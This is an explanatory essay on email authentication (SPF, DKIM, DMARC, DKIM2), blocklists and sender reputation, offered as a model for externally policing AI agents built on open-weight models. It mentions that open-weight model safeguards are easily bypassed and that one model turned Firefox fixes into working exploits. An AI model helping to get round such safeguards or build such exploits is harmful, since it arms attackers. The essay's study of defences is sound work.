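# Email sender authentication and spam control as a model for policing AI agents

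## Why compare AI agents with spam?

Email spam is unsolicited bulk mail, most often sent to advertise or defraud. Nobody has ever controlled the software that sends it, but spam became tolerable, largely because receiving mail services learned to check who had sent a message, remember how each sender behaved and refuse mail from the worst of them. Some researchers and engineers now ask whether the same approach could restrain AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on other systems, such as websites, mail servers or payment services. The question matters most for agents that run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which no one can recall after release. Infrastructure policing here means rules that outside services apply to the agents that use them, rather than rules inside the agent's own software.

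### How a message travels

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), whose first version is more than forty years old. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the 2008 standard, describes this exchange as a lock-step dialogue in which the sending server issues a command and the receiving server answers with a numbered reply.

Suppose Ana, whose address is at example.org, writes to Ben at example.net. Her mail program sends the message to her provider's server, which must then find the server that accepts mail for Ben's domain, the part of his address after the @ sign. Her provider's server looks up the domain in the domain name system (DNS), a public directory in which each domain's owner publishes records about it. The MX, or "mail exchanger", record names the server that accepts the domain's mail. Another record gives that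 server's IP address, the number other machines on the internet use to reach it.

Ana's server then connects to Ben's and gives its own name. It sends a MAIL command with the originator's address, to which any error report should go, and a RCPT command with Ben's address. These two addresses make up the envelope. The server then transmits the content, which is a header (with lines such as From, To and Subject) and the body of the message. If Ben's server replies to the content with the code 250, it has accepted responsibility for delivering the message or reporting a failure. A reply of 550 is a refusal. If a message passes through intermediate servers, the same exchange takes place at each hop.

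Ben does not normally see the envelope. His mail program shows him the From line, which is part of the message's content. SMTP does not require the address in that line to match the one in the envelope, and Klensin writes that there is "no inherent relationship" between envelope and header addresses. A fraudster can therefore put his own address in the envelope and a bank's address in the From line, and a server that follows the basic protocol will deliver the message.

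Honest senders also use the freedom to enter an address other than their own, so it is not a simple oversight. An assistant may write on behalf of a manager, or a company may want its error reports to go to a different mailbox from its replies. For this reason, Klensin calls efforts to stop users from entering other addresses "largely misguided". Any later check on the sender had to catch fraud without disrupting these legitimate uses.

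The receiving server has one piece of evidence that does not rest on the sender's word, which is the IP address of the connecting machine. It can check that address against DNS records. In *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, draft guidance from the body that writes internet standards, Klensin and Murchison (2026) accept that a server may refuse all mail from a client if the name the client gives has no DNS record matching its IP address. They say a mismatch indicates a badly configured server at best and an abusive one at worst. They are more cautious about the "Received" lines that servers add to a message to record its route, because a sender can easily forge them. An IP address is also limited as evidence because it identifies a machine, not a person, and the machine's owner may not know that a criminal has hijacked it.

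### Why anyone could send under any name

Email began on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Dave Crocker, who helped write the early mail standards, disputes the idea that the early system was more secure. In a mailing-list exchange with another veteran of the network, he recalled that people could always put any name they liked in the From line, and that he knew of no software on those machines that enforced usage rules (Crocker, 2025, *Why is there (still) spam...?*). He thought the difference was that a small, closed community can hold its members to account much more easily.

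An episode from 1978 fits his description. A marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to around 400 ARPANET users. Almost all of them were annoyed, a representative of the network got him to promise not to do it again, and nobody else tried for a long time. This kind of control stopped working in the mid-1990s, when the internet opened to commerce and senders no longer had a reputation with their recipients to lose.

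Technical barriers did not replace the social ones. Mail server programs were free and ran on ordinary computers. Bulk-mailing programs also circulated openly, and sending one more message cost practically nothing. No authority licensed either kind of program or the people who ran it. Klensin writes that even "fairly casual users" can connect directly to a receiving server and write a message that will fool a naive reader about where it came from. Crocker notes, however, that everyone who goes online today still gets authorisation from somebody, such as an employer or an access provider. But there are now many such bodies, with different rules, and a sender expelled by one can move to another.

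Anyone could send email, but nobody had a duty to accept it. Klensin describes it as well established that a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site that runs it. Receivers could do this without the sender's cooperation, without access to the sender's software and without waiting for a law. Klensin also warns that if sites refuse mail too freely, email will lose one of its main strengths, its ability to reach nearly everyone.

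### Software that no one can recall

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments, for example by making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike chatbots, agents act on the world directly instead of only talking to a user, and unlike traditional software, they can adapt to loosely specified instructions.

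Most work on making agents safe tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Chan and colleagues distinguish these measures from "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with others. They compare changing the agent to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. They see the two approaches as often complementary. They favor building infrastructure partly because limiting what an agent can interact with also limits the damage it can do.

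The developer of a closed model, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service, can watch how people use it, change its behaviour and cut off abusers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all these powers on release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass such a model's safeguards because no one controls access to it. Stopping a harmful open-weight agent is therefore similar to stopping bulk-mailing software in 1998. The program is on other people's computers and will stay there, so the remaining opportunity to stop it is when it needs something from a service that someone else runs.

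Several people have compared AI agents with email and drawn different lessons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the comparison to argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. John Levine, a long-standing contributor to email standards, has shared lessons from email with the engineers drafting Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated web clients to sign their requests. Another writer, Coyne, starts from the law on spam.

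The comparison matters in practice partly because downloadable (open-weight) models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

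*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure in the same range. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight release. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

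There are reasons to think that such figures flatter the open models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies with the skill in question, and for policing agents the most relevant skill is probably hacking:

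| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, leading model on 3 December | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for previous open-weight models. The gap may widen again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimated gap of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include many of the strongest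 open-weight ones, as the United States tightens access to advanced chips and American labs make their models harder to imitate.

Even nine months is a short time to prepare. If a developer blocks a dangerous use of its closed model, someone will probably be able to download a similarly capable model within a year. Running one doesn't always take a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

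In a result from the same collection, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. An operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent) could do this work on their own hardware, where no website or mail provider could see it. Outside services have a chance to intervene when the operator tries to deliver the attack to victims, for example through a web host or by email.

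### Three meanings of "less spam"

A claim that some measure produced "less spam" can refer to the amount that people send, the amount that reaches inboxes or the harm that results. These quantities can move in opposite directions, and a good deal of confusion about whether spam control worked comes from running them together. A simple identity connects them:

total harm = messages sent × leak rate × average harm per message that arrives

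The leak rate is the share of harmful attempts that get past the checks. The figures below are invented to show how the three quantities can diverge.

| | Messages sent | Leak rate | Messages that arrive | Average loss per arrival | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk advertising fraud | 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| The same fraud after filters improve | 5,000,000 | 1% | 50,000 | $0.01 | $500 |
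| Targeted payment fraud | 200 | 50% | 100 | $500 | $50,000 |

Between the first row and the second, filters become ten times as strict and the spammer responds by sending five times as much. The problem has grown fivefold for a network engineer who counts traffic, but halved for users. In the last row, the criminals have switched from bulk mail to business email compromise, in which they pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Losses are fifty times as large as at the start, even though both the traffic and the inboxes look far cleaner.

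A single forged email can have a large effect that a count of messages sent or received would not show. In October 2013, someone posing as Fingerprint Cards, a Swedish company, emailed a news agency claiming that Samsung had offered to buy the company. Fingerprint Cards' share price rose by 50 per cent.

For AI agents, the corresponding quantities are the number of harmful attempts that agents make, the number that get past the services they target, and the damage that follows. Infrastructure policing directly affects the leak rate, the share of attempts that get through. It reduces the number of attempts only if repeated failure makes operators give up, which is far from certain when another attempt costs very little. Its effect on damage depends on which attempts get through. Partial containment means that harm continues at a tolerable level, so judging it requires measuring damage, which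 is usually the hardest of the three to measure. A website that reports blocking 99 per cent of malicious agent requests gives its own leak rate, but not the number of requests agents made or the damage done by the remaining 1 per cent.

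## How does a mail server check who sent a message?

Mail servers use three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to find out which internet domain is responsible for a message. Each relies on DNS records that normally only the domain's owner can publish. The receiving server compares the message with these records. A criminal can type a bank's domain into a message but normally cannot change the bank's records. The result shows whether the domain's owner authorised the message, but not whether the owner is honest.

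### SPF: a list of permitted servers

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain owner list the servers that may send its mail. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, sets out the current version. A bank that sends all its mail from one server might publish this record:

```
bank.example   TXT   "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
```

TXT is the type of DNS record that holds plain text. The rest of the line identifies the record as SPF, permits one IP address and, with "-all", denies permission to every other machine. An owner can also list ranges of addresses or refer to another company's list. The owner of a domain that never sends mail can publish "v=spf1 -all", which permits no machine.

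The receiver checks the sender when the sending server gives the envelope address in its MAIL command. It takes the domain from that address, fetches the domain's SPF record and looks for the connecting machine's IP address on the list. The message's content has not arrived yet, so the receiver can refuse the mail without having to receive it in full. Domain owners who are unsure that their list is complete can choose a milder ending than "-all", but Kitterman warns that the receiver then cannot say definitely that a machine lacks permission. The standard does not require receivers to act in any particular way on a pass or a fail.

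An SPF pass shows that the owner of the envelope domain permits the sending machine to send its mail. SPF does not check the From line, which Ben sees. A fraudster can register a domain, publish an SPF record for his own server, use that domain in the envelope and still write a bank's address in the From line.

An SPF pass is also only as reliable as the domain owner's list of approved machines. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, note that receivers enforced SPF laxly for years, so many owners published extremely broad records covering large networks. Anyone who can send mail from a machine in those networks can get a pass that the domain's owner never intended.

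### DKIM: a signature on the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) attaches a cryptographic signature to the message itself. In the words of Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, it allows the owner of a domain to "claim some responsibility" for a message. The owner creates a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them:

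```
news._domainkey.bank.example   TXT   "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIBIjANBgkq..."
```

The string after "p=" is the public key, cut short here. "news" is a selector, a label that lets one domain have several keys. A bank can give each department or outside supplier its own key and withdraw one without affecting the others.

To sign a message, the sending server computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the body and of chosen header lines, normally including From and Subject. It signs the result with the private key and adds a header line containing the signature, the signing domain and the selector. The receiver uses the domain and selector to find the public key, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.

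A pass therefore shows that someone with access to the domain's private key signed this content and that the signed parts have not changed since. Unlike SPF, it does not depend on which machine delivered the message. Web Bot Auth also uses signatures that a site can check against a published key.

DKIM has a gap similar to SPF's, since the signing domain need not match the From line. Herr and Levine point out that a message can carry a valid signature from any domain, including a criminal's. The receiver can also infer little from a missing signature, because DKIM provides no way to learn whether a domain signs all its mail. The signature does not cover the envelope, so it does not record the signer's intended recipients.

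### DMARC: a match with the visible address

DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, connects the other two checks to the address that the reader sees. The bank might publish:

```
_dmarc.bank.example   TXT   "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example"
```

The receiver takes the domain from the From line, puts "_dmarc" in front of it and looks up the record. It then applies this rule:

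```
DMARC pass = (SPF pass  and  envelope domain aligns with From domain)
             or
             (DKIM pass and  signing domain aligns with From domain)
```

Alignment means the two domains match. Strict alignment requires them to be identical, while relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that they belong to the same organisation, so news.bank.example aligns with bank.example. According to Herr and Levine, nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

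The owner uses the "p" in the record to tell receivers what it would like them to do with mail that fails. With "none" the owner expresses no preference, with "quarantine" it calls failures suspicious, and with "reject" it says they are not valid uses of its name. The receiver still decides, and may accept a message that fails or refuse one that passes because of its content or the sender's past behaviour.

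Participating receivers should send a summary to the domain owner's "rua" address at least once a day, covering the mail they have seen under the domain's name and the results of their checks. These summaries reveal forgers, but Herr and Levine suggest that they may be more useful for revealing the owner's own mistakes. In all but the simplest organisations, someone will have overlooked a server or forgotten a contract with a mailing company. Owners therefore usually begin with "none", read the reports and fix what is broken, which can take many months, before they ask receivers to block failures. DMARC also provides for reports on individual failed messages, but most receivers decline to send those for privacy reasons.

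A DMARC pass shows that the owner of the domain in the From line authorised its use in this message. The checks cover only the domain, so they cannot show whether Ana or a colleague wrote a message sent from an example.org address. Messages from a criminal who has taken over Ana's account will also pass.

### A bank's newsletter and a fraudster's domain

Suppose the bank hires an outside company, whose domain is mailer.example, to send its newsletter. Ben receives a message from news@bank.example. The mailing company wants to handle the error reports itself, so the envelope's return address is bounces@mailer.example.

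1. Ben's server takes mailer.example from the envelope and fetches its SPF record. The connecting machine is on the list. SPF passes, but for mailer.example.
2. The message carries a DKIM signature from bank.example with the selector "news". The bank has published the matching public key in its own DNS and the mailing company holds the private key. DKIM passes for bank.example.
3. The From line contains bank.example, so Ben's server fetches the bank's DMARC record. The SPF pass does not count because mailer.example and bank.example belong to different organisations. The DKIM pass does count, and one aligned pass is enough. DMARC passes.

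If the mailing company had signed only with its own domain, both SPF and DKIM would have passed, but DMARC would still have failed. Ben's server might then have refused a newsletter that the bank had paid for. This error is common in DMARC reports, and the bank can correct it by publishing a key for its supplier.

Suppose a fraudster writes the bank's real address in the From line and sends the message from his own server. He can pass SPF and DKIM for a domain he owns, but that domain does not align with bank.example, and he cannot sign the message with the bank's key. The message fails DMARC, and the bank has used its DMARC record to ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

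The fraudster can easily register bank-alerts.example instead, publish an SPF record that lists his server, create a DKIM key and add a DMARC record with the strictest policy. His next message comes from security@bank-alerts.example, and every domain in it matches.

| Message | Domain in From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's newsletter | bank.example | Pass for mailer.example | Pass for bank.example | Pass |
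| Forgery of the bank's address | bank.example | Pass for crook.example | Pass for crook.example | Fail |
| Look-alike domain | bank-alerts.example | Pass for bank-alerts.example | Pass for bank-alerts.example | Pass |

The fraudster's look-alike does better than the bank's own newsletter because both of its underlying checks align. The checks worked correctly, since the owner of bank-alerts.example did authorise the message. Herr and Levine say that DMARC can directly combat only some kinds of exact-domain spoofing. They say it does not directly combat the use of similar-looking domains or abuse of the display name, the free text such as "Your Bank" that many mail programs show beside or instead of the address.

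Archebelle-Smith, in *Email authentication*, an article for the mail provider Fastmail, concedes the same point but argues that authentication still makes impersonation considerably more costly and complex. That seems right, although a domain costs little compared with what a targeted fraud could bring in. Archebelle-Smith also observes that a human reader may notice an extra character in a domain, while an AI assistant acting on a user's mail may not stop to check. Authentication doesn't help in that case, because the lookalike domain passes.

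Authentication gives the receiver a domain name that it can reliably connect with past and future messages. Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate than an IP address's, since domains tend to stay the same for longer. A newly registered domain has no past messages on which to base a reputation.

### From rival proposals to a standard

In 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes internet standards, set up a working group called MARID to agree on one way for domains to list their permitted servers. The members could not agree, partly because Microsoft claimed patent rights over part of a leading proposal, and the group closed within the year. In 2006 the IETF published both SPF and Microsoft's rival scheme, Sender ID, as experiments. SPF became more widely used, and it became a proposed standard in 2014.

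DKIM had an easier path. Allman, Callas and colleagues (2007) set out the first standard version in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*. They worked for Sendmail, PGP, Yahoo and Cisco, so both mail software companies and a large mailbox provider (a service that receives and stores mail for its users) supported the design. The 2011 document by Crocker and colleagues replaced theirs.

A group of mailbox providers and companies often impersonated by criminals launched DMARC in 2012. It spread for years without being a standard, because the IETF had published the original specification only for information. On 20 May 2026 the IETF replaced that specification with three standards-track RFCs (Requests for Comments, the IETF's numbered publications): RFC 9989, edited by Herr and Levine, for the core protocol, RFC 9990 for summary reports, and RFC 9991 for reports on single failures.

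The largest technical change is to relaxed alignment. A receiver must determine which domains belong to the same organisation. Comparing the last two parts of each name does not work, because bank.co.uk and shop.co.uk have different owners. Receivers used to check a list of endings, such as .com and .co.uk, under which independent organisations register names. But the old specification required no particular list or update schedule, so two receivers could get different results for the same message.

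RFC 9989 replaces the list with a "tree walk" through the DNS. For a message from a.mail.example.com, the receiver looks for DMARC records at that name, then at mail.example.com, example.com and finally com. Unless a record contains a tag that marks the boundary explicitly, the shortest name with a valid record identifies the organisation. A malicious sender could use a domain with hundreds of parts to make the receiver send hundreds of queries, so the standard limits the walk to eight queries and skips the middle of longer names. As a result, receivers may never see a record that a legitimate department publishes deep inside a very long name.

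Among the smaller changes, owners can now state a separate policy for nonexistent subdomains, which forgers might otherwise invent. They can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to a given percentage of failures. Instead, they can use a test setting to request treatment one step milder than the stated policy, so that "reject" becomes "quarantine". The working group also discussed dropping SPF from DMARC because of the overly broad records, but did not reach agreement.

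### Why forwarding and mailing lists fail the checks

All three checks work best when mail goes straight from the sender's server to the recipient's, but much legitimate mail takes another route. Herr and Levine describe a customer who gives her bank an address at a university's alumni service, which forwards everything to her real mailbox. The final server receives the message from the university's IP address, but the envelope still contains the bank's domain. The university is not on the bank's SPF list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature will generally survive because the university has not altered the content. For this reason, the new standard forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

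Mailing lists can undermine both checks. A list typically puts its own address in the envelope, so SPF passes for the list's domain, which does not align with the author's. If the list also adds a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body, it invalidates the author's DKIM signature. DMARC then fails, even though the author wrote the message and the subscribers asked to receive it.

This became a serious problem in April 2014, when Yahoo published a "reject" policy for the domain its ordinary users wrote from. Other providers began refusing messages that Yahoo users had posted to mailing lists. The refusals could also affect people who didn't use Yahoo. If Ben's provider honours a "reject" policy and refuses a list message, the list's software may treat Ben's address as invalid and cancel his subscription. Ben then loses mail he wanted, even though the domain owner, the list and his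 provider each followed reasonable rules.

Martin, Lear and colleagues (2016) catalogued these failures and possible remedies in *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. They judged that the effect could be significant for a limited subset of email. Meanwhile, list operators began to rewrite the From line themselves. Some replace the author's address with the list's. Others change bob@example.com to an address like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, so that replies can still reach the author. DMARC then passes again, but the From line, which it was meant to protect, no longer contains the author's real address.

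The 2026 standard tells receivers not to reject a message solely because of a "reject" policy. If they have no other evidence, they should treat it as suspicious instead. It also advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish "reject" at all. Herr and Levine report that few receivers make allowances for indirect mail, and they consider it unlikely that their document will change that. Receivers can evidently turn a domain owner's stated preference into a strict rule, whatever the intent, and the system's designers have limited power to stop them.

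The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to help receivers authenticate mail that a mailing list had altered. A list that used ARC would check each message on arrival, record the results and sign that record before changing anything. The final receiver could then see that the author's message had been valid when it reached the list. However, the receiver had to trust the list's record, since a criminal could run a server that attached a false record to forged mail. Each receiver therefore had to decide which intermediaries to trust.

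Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, a draft from April, propose to end the experiment and recommend that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on ARC. According to the working group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, ARC has had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". The charter set November 2026 as the date for requesting approval of the change. Seth Blank, the group's chair, wrote in a personal capacity early in 2026 that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. He wanted to leave ARC's status alone until a successor was ready. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as adoption, because many servers can add ARC records without many receivers acting on them.

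### Replayed mail and the DKIM2 draft

Another weakness of DKIM is replay. A criminal obtains a validly signed copy of a message with harmful content and sends it in bulk from machines unrelated to the signer. The signature covers the content but not the envelope, so it remains valid on every copy. If the signing domain aligns with the From line, DMARC passes too, and the criminal benefits from the signer's good reputation. The receiver can't just refuse repeated copies of a signed message, because legitimate forwarding and mailing lists also produce them.

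DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, deals with both replay and mailing lists. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a system in which each organisation that passes a message on adds its own signature, which covers the sender and recipient addresses in the envelope at that step. Together the signatures form a "chain of custody" from the author to the final mailbox.

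Suppose the criminal now takes a signed message addressed to one mailbox and sends it to Ben. Ben's address does not match the recipient recorded in the latest signature, which exposes the replay. The criminal could add another signature to account for the extra step, but he would have to sign with a domain he controls, and receivers could hold that domain responsible.

Under DKIM2, a mailing list that alters a message also attaches a "recipe", a set of instructions for reconstructing the previous version. Ben's server can use the recipe to remove the list's footer, check Ana's original signature and see exactly what the list changed. Under ARC, the server had only the list's own account of what the list had received.

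The design is unfinished. The ninth revision of the draft under its current name appeared on 1 November 2026 and expires in May 2027 unless the authors update it. The working group has adopted the draft but has not submitted it for approval as a standard. Its authors work for Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, which suggests that some large receivers would use it. Herr (2026) has begun a companion draft, *DKIM2 Best Practices*, with advice on deployment.

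People also disagree about how much DKIM2 should do. The IETF's draft *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (April 2026) welcomes the signatures over envelope addresses as an improvement and treats them as sufficient against the main threats, but it objects to the recipes for changes to a message's body. Without the recipes, DKIM2 would be simpler to deploy, but receivers could not check an author's signature after a mailing list had edited the text. Either version would need wide adoption before receivers could treat a missing chain as suspicious, and ARC, published in 2019, did not achieve wide adoption in its first seven years.

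### Failures on both sides of the check

Even when a domain publishes the right records, receivers may still accept forged messages. Hu and Wang reported at the USENIX Security conference in 2018 that some mail providers did. Receivers have since become stricter, and Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders in 2024. Stricter enforcement makes false positives, in which a receiver blocks a legitimate message, more important.

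In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, presented at a workshop in February 2026, Hager and Petrlic investigated such errors after companies reported that receivers were rejecting correctly authenticated mail. Over four months, they sent 109,649 identical messages with valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC settings from six domains to accounts at Microsoft and Google. They varied the DKIM key length and the company hosting the domain's DNS records, and counted how often the receiver reported a temporary error instead of completing the DKIM check.

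| Length of DKIM key | Errors with DNS at Amazon Route 53 | Errors with DNS at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

The errors occurred only at the Microsoft accounts. They did not vary with the time of day, so an overloaded server is a less likely cause. The pattern fits a limit on the size of DNS replies. Traditionally a reply could contain at most 512 bytes, and larger ones need either an extension called EDNS or a retry over a slower type of connection. A 2,048-bit key takes up 410 bytes. Cloudflare's replies with a key of this size fit within the limit, but Amazon's exceed it because they include about 140 bytes of additional information. With a 4,096-bit key, both companies' replies are too large.

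Hager and Petrlic conclude that Microsoft's service handles large DNS replies badly, and they found a Microsoft DNS server that does not support EDNS. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because that server answers queries about where to deliver mail for Microsoft's customers and may not be what fetches senders' DKIM keys. The differences by key length and DNS host are more persuasive than the diagnosis. The percentages measure failed DKIM checks, not lost messages, because a message that fails DKIM can still pass DMARC with an aligned SPF pass.

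SPF can have a similar problem. Many online services ask a company to prove that it controls its domain by adding a line of text to its DNS, and companies rarely remove these lines afterwards. In December 2025, adobe.com had 69 text records, 67 of them only for such proofs. A receiver looking up the SPF record must fetch all 69, a total of 5,455 bytes. Hager and Petrlic could not observe Adobe's mail, so they added artificial entries to one of their own domains until its DNS reply exceeded 1,232 bytes, the recommended maximum. The number of temporary SPF errors doubled from the month of the change. They compared only one domain over time, so the increase may have had other causes.

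The 1,024-bit keys produced no errors, but they are the weakest of the three, and Germany's federal information security agency has required more than 3,000 bits since 2025. A company that follows the agency's advice may therefore lose more legitimate mail than one that ignores it.

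## How do reputation scores and blocklists decide what gets through?

Shein (2025), who runs an internet provider that dates from 1989, recalls in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al* that another keynote speaker at the 2003 MIT Spam Conference described the new methods of sender authentication. Shein asked whether spammers would simply learn to authenticate their mail. If they did, he said, he would know "with great certainty" only that a message came from a company called Phishing R Us. The speaker agreed that spammers would learn to do this, but said the methods would still work because reputation systems would follow.

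A sender's reputation is a receiver's estimate of how the sender will behave, based on how it has behaved before. Early supporters of authentication expected spammers to adapt. In *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, Wong included a chapter called "For Spammers", whose headings advise them to publish SPF records, buy their own domains, reuse expired ones and try to fool reputation services. A columnist for eWeek thought spammers who authenticated were "playing right into our hands", because receivers could then look up their records. Looking up a record only works if the spammer keeps a name long enough to acquire a bad one.

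### Looking up an address in a blocklist

A blocklist is a published list of addresses or domains whose traffic receivers may refuse. Most operators publish their lists through the DNS, which every mail server already uses. Suppose a machine with the IP address 203.0.113.45 connects to Ben's server, which consults a list at bl.example.

1. Ben's server reverses the four parts of the address, because DNS names put the most general part last and IP addresses put it first.
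2. It adds the list's domain and looks up the resulting name in the DNS.
3. The list's DNS server returns a code if the address is on the list. Otherwise it replies that the name does not exist.
4. If there is a code, Ben's server can also fetch a text record that gives the reason for the listing.
5. Ben's server refuses the connection, or counts the listing as one piece of evidence among several.

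```
Query:   45.113.0.203.bl.example
Reply:   127.0.0.2     (on the list)
   or:   NXDOMAIN      (no such name, so not on the list)
```

A blocklist replies to a query with a code in the form of an IP address. Addresses that begin with 127 never lead to another machine, so list operators can assign their own meanings to them. *Blacklists Compared* (2012), a survey by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, records many of these codes. Spamhaus, a British blocklist operator, uses 127.0.0.2 for entries on its main list of spam sources. Another list used 127.0.0.9 for open proxies, which relay traffic for anybody and so hide its origin. The survey also found a list with a code for domains that its operator had first seen more than seven days earlier.

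List operators often find spammers with spamtraps, email addresses that no real person uses. Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian explain in *Shades of Grey* (2008) that spammers pick up these addresses when they search the web for recipients. When a machine has sent mail to more than a certain number of traps, the operator lists its IP address. Other lists contain domains that appear in links inside spam. They can help a receiver catch a message from a machine that nobody has listed yet.

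A blocklist lookup takes one short query and can happen before the message's content arrives. *Improving Spam Blacklisting Through Dynamic Thresholding* (2010) notes that blocklists spare receivers from running more resource-intensive content filters and often catch mail that those filters miss.

### From MAPS to Spamhaus

Internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie kept an early list of addresses that had sent spam. Their organisation, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), dates from 1996, and its Real-time Blackhole List from 1997. Vixie first distributed the list to network routers, so subscribers dropped all traffic from a listed network, including its websites. Eric Ziegast, a colleague, then devised the DNS version, which let a mail server refuse only the mail.

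MAPS staff and volunteers tried repeatedly to contact the people responsible for an address before listing it. This protected honest operators who had been careless, but it also let spammers delay a listing by keeping the discussion going. Other lists added addresses more quickly. The Open Relay Behavior-modification System, for example, tested mail servers automatically and listed any that would pass on mail from strangers. At the time, many people considered it acceptable to run such a server, and some thought the testing itself was abusive.

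Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in 1998. MAPS began to charge for its lists in 2001, and the security company Trend Micro bought its successor in 2005. Some spammers sued list operators, and in 2003 unknown attackers flooded several operators with traffic. One of them, Osirusoft, closed its lists that August after weeks of attacks.

Fleizach, Voelker and Savage (2007) write in *Slicing Spam with Occam's Razor* that spammers sent the vast majority of spam through botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one party's control, to evade blocklists. Listing these computers one at a time works poorly because there are so many of them and a home connection's IP address may change from one day to the next.

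MAPS and Spamhaus also listed whole ranges of home connections, MAPS on its Dialup Users List and Spamhaus on its Policy Block List. Home computers normally send mail through their provider's server, so if one connects directly to a stranger's mail server, a criminal has probably hijacked it. The list operator can list a machine based on its type of connection, without evidence against that particular machine. The rule also catches hobbyists and small businesses that run their own mail servers on such connections.

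In November 2012, SDSC tested 41,405 IP addresses and found 36,625 of them on at least one of the lists in its main comparison. Of all the addresses tested, 16,962, or 41 per cent, were on the Policy Block List through entries made by Spamhaus itself. This suggests that rules about types of connection accounted for many of the listings, though the count does not show how many of these machines had sent spam.

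Krohlas, writing for Spamhaus in *Reputation*, says that blocklists have since moved from yes-or-no answers to reputation scores and more attention to context.

### How Gmail scored a domain

A large mailbox provider can also build a private record of senders from its own traffic. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Google did this for Gmail. The system scored domains that had passed an authentication check, because scoring an unverified domain would punish whoever a spammer impersonated.

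Few domains published authentication records in 2006. According to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a detailed summary of the paper, Google used SPF and DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. If a domain had no SPF record, Google guessed whether the sending machine was likely to belong to it. Google could authenticate 74 per cent of legitimate mail and about 40 per cent of spam this way.

Based on these figures, about two thirds of the mail that passed authentication would have been spam if four in five incoming messages were spam, roughly the share that Sinha and colleagues found on a university network two years later. A pass alone was therefore poor evidence of an honest sender.

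The score ran from 0, for a domain that sent only spam, to 100, for one that sent none. Simplified, the calculation is:

```
score = 100 × legitimate messages / all messages
```

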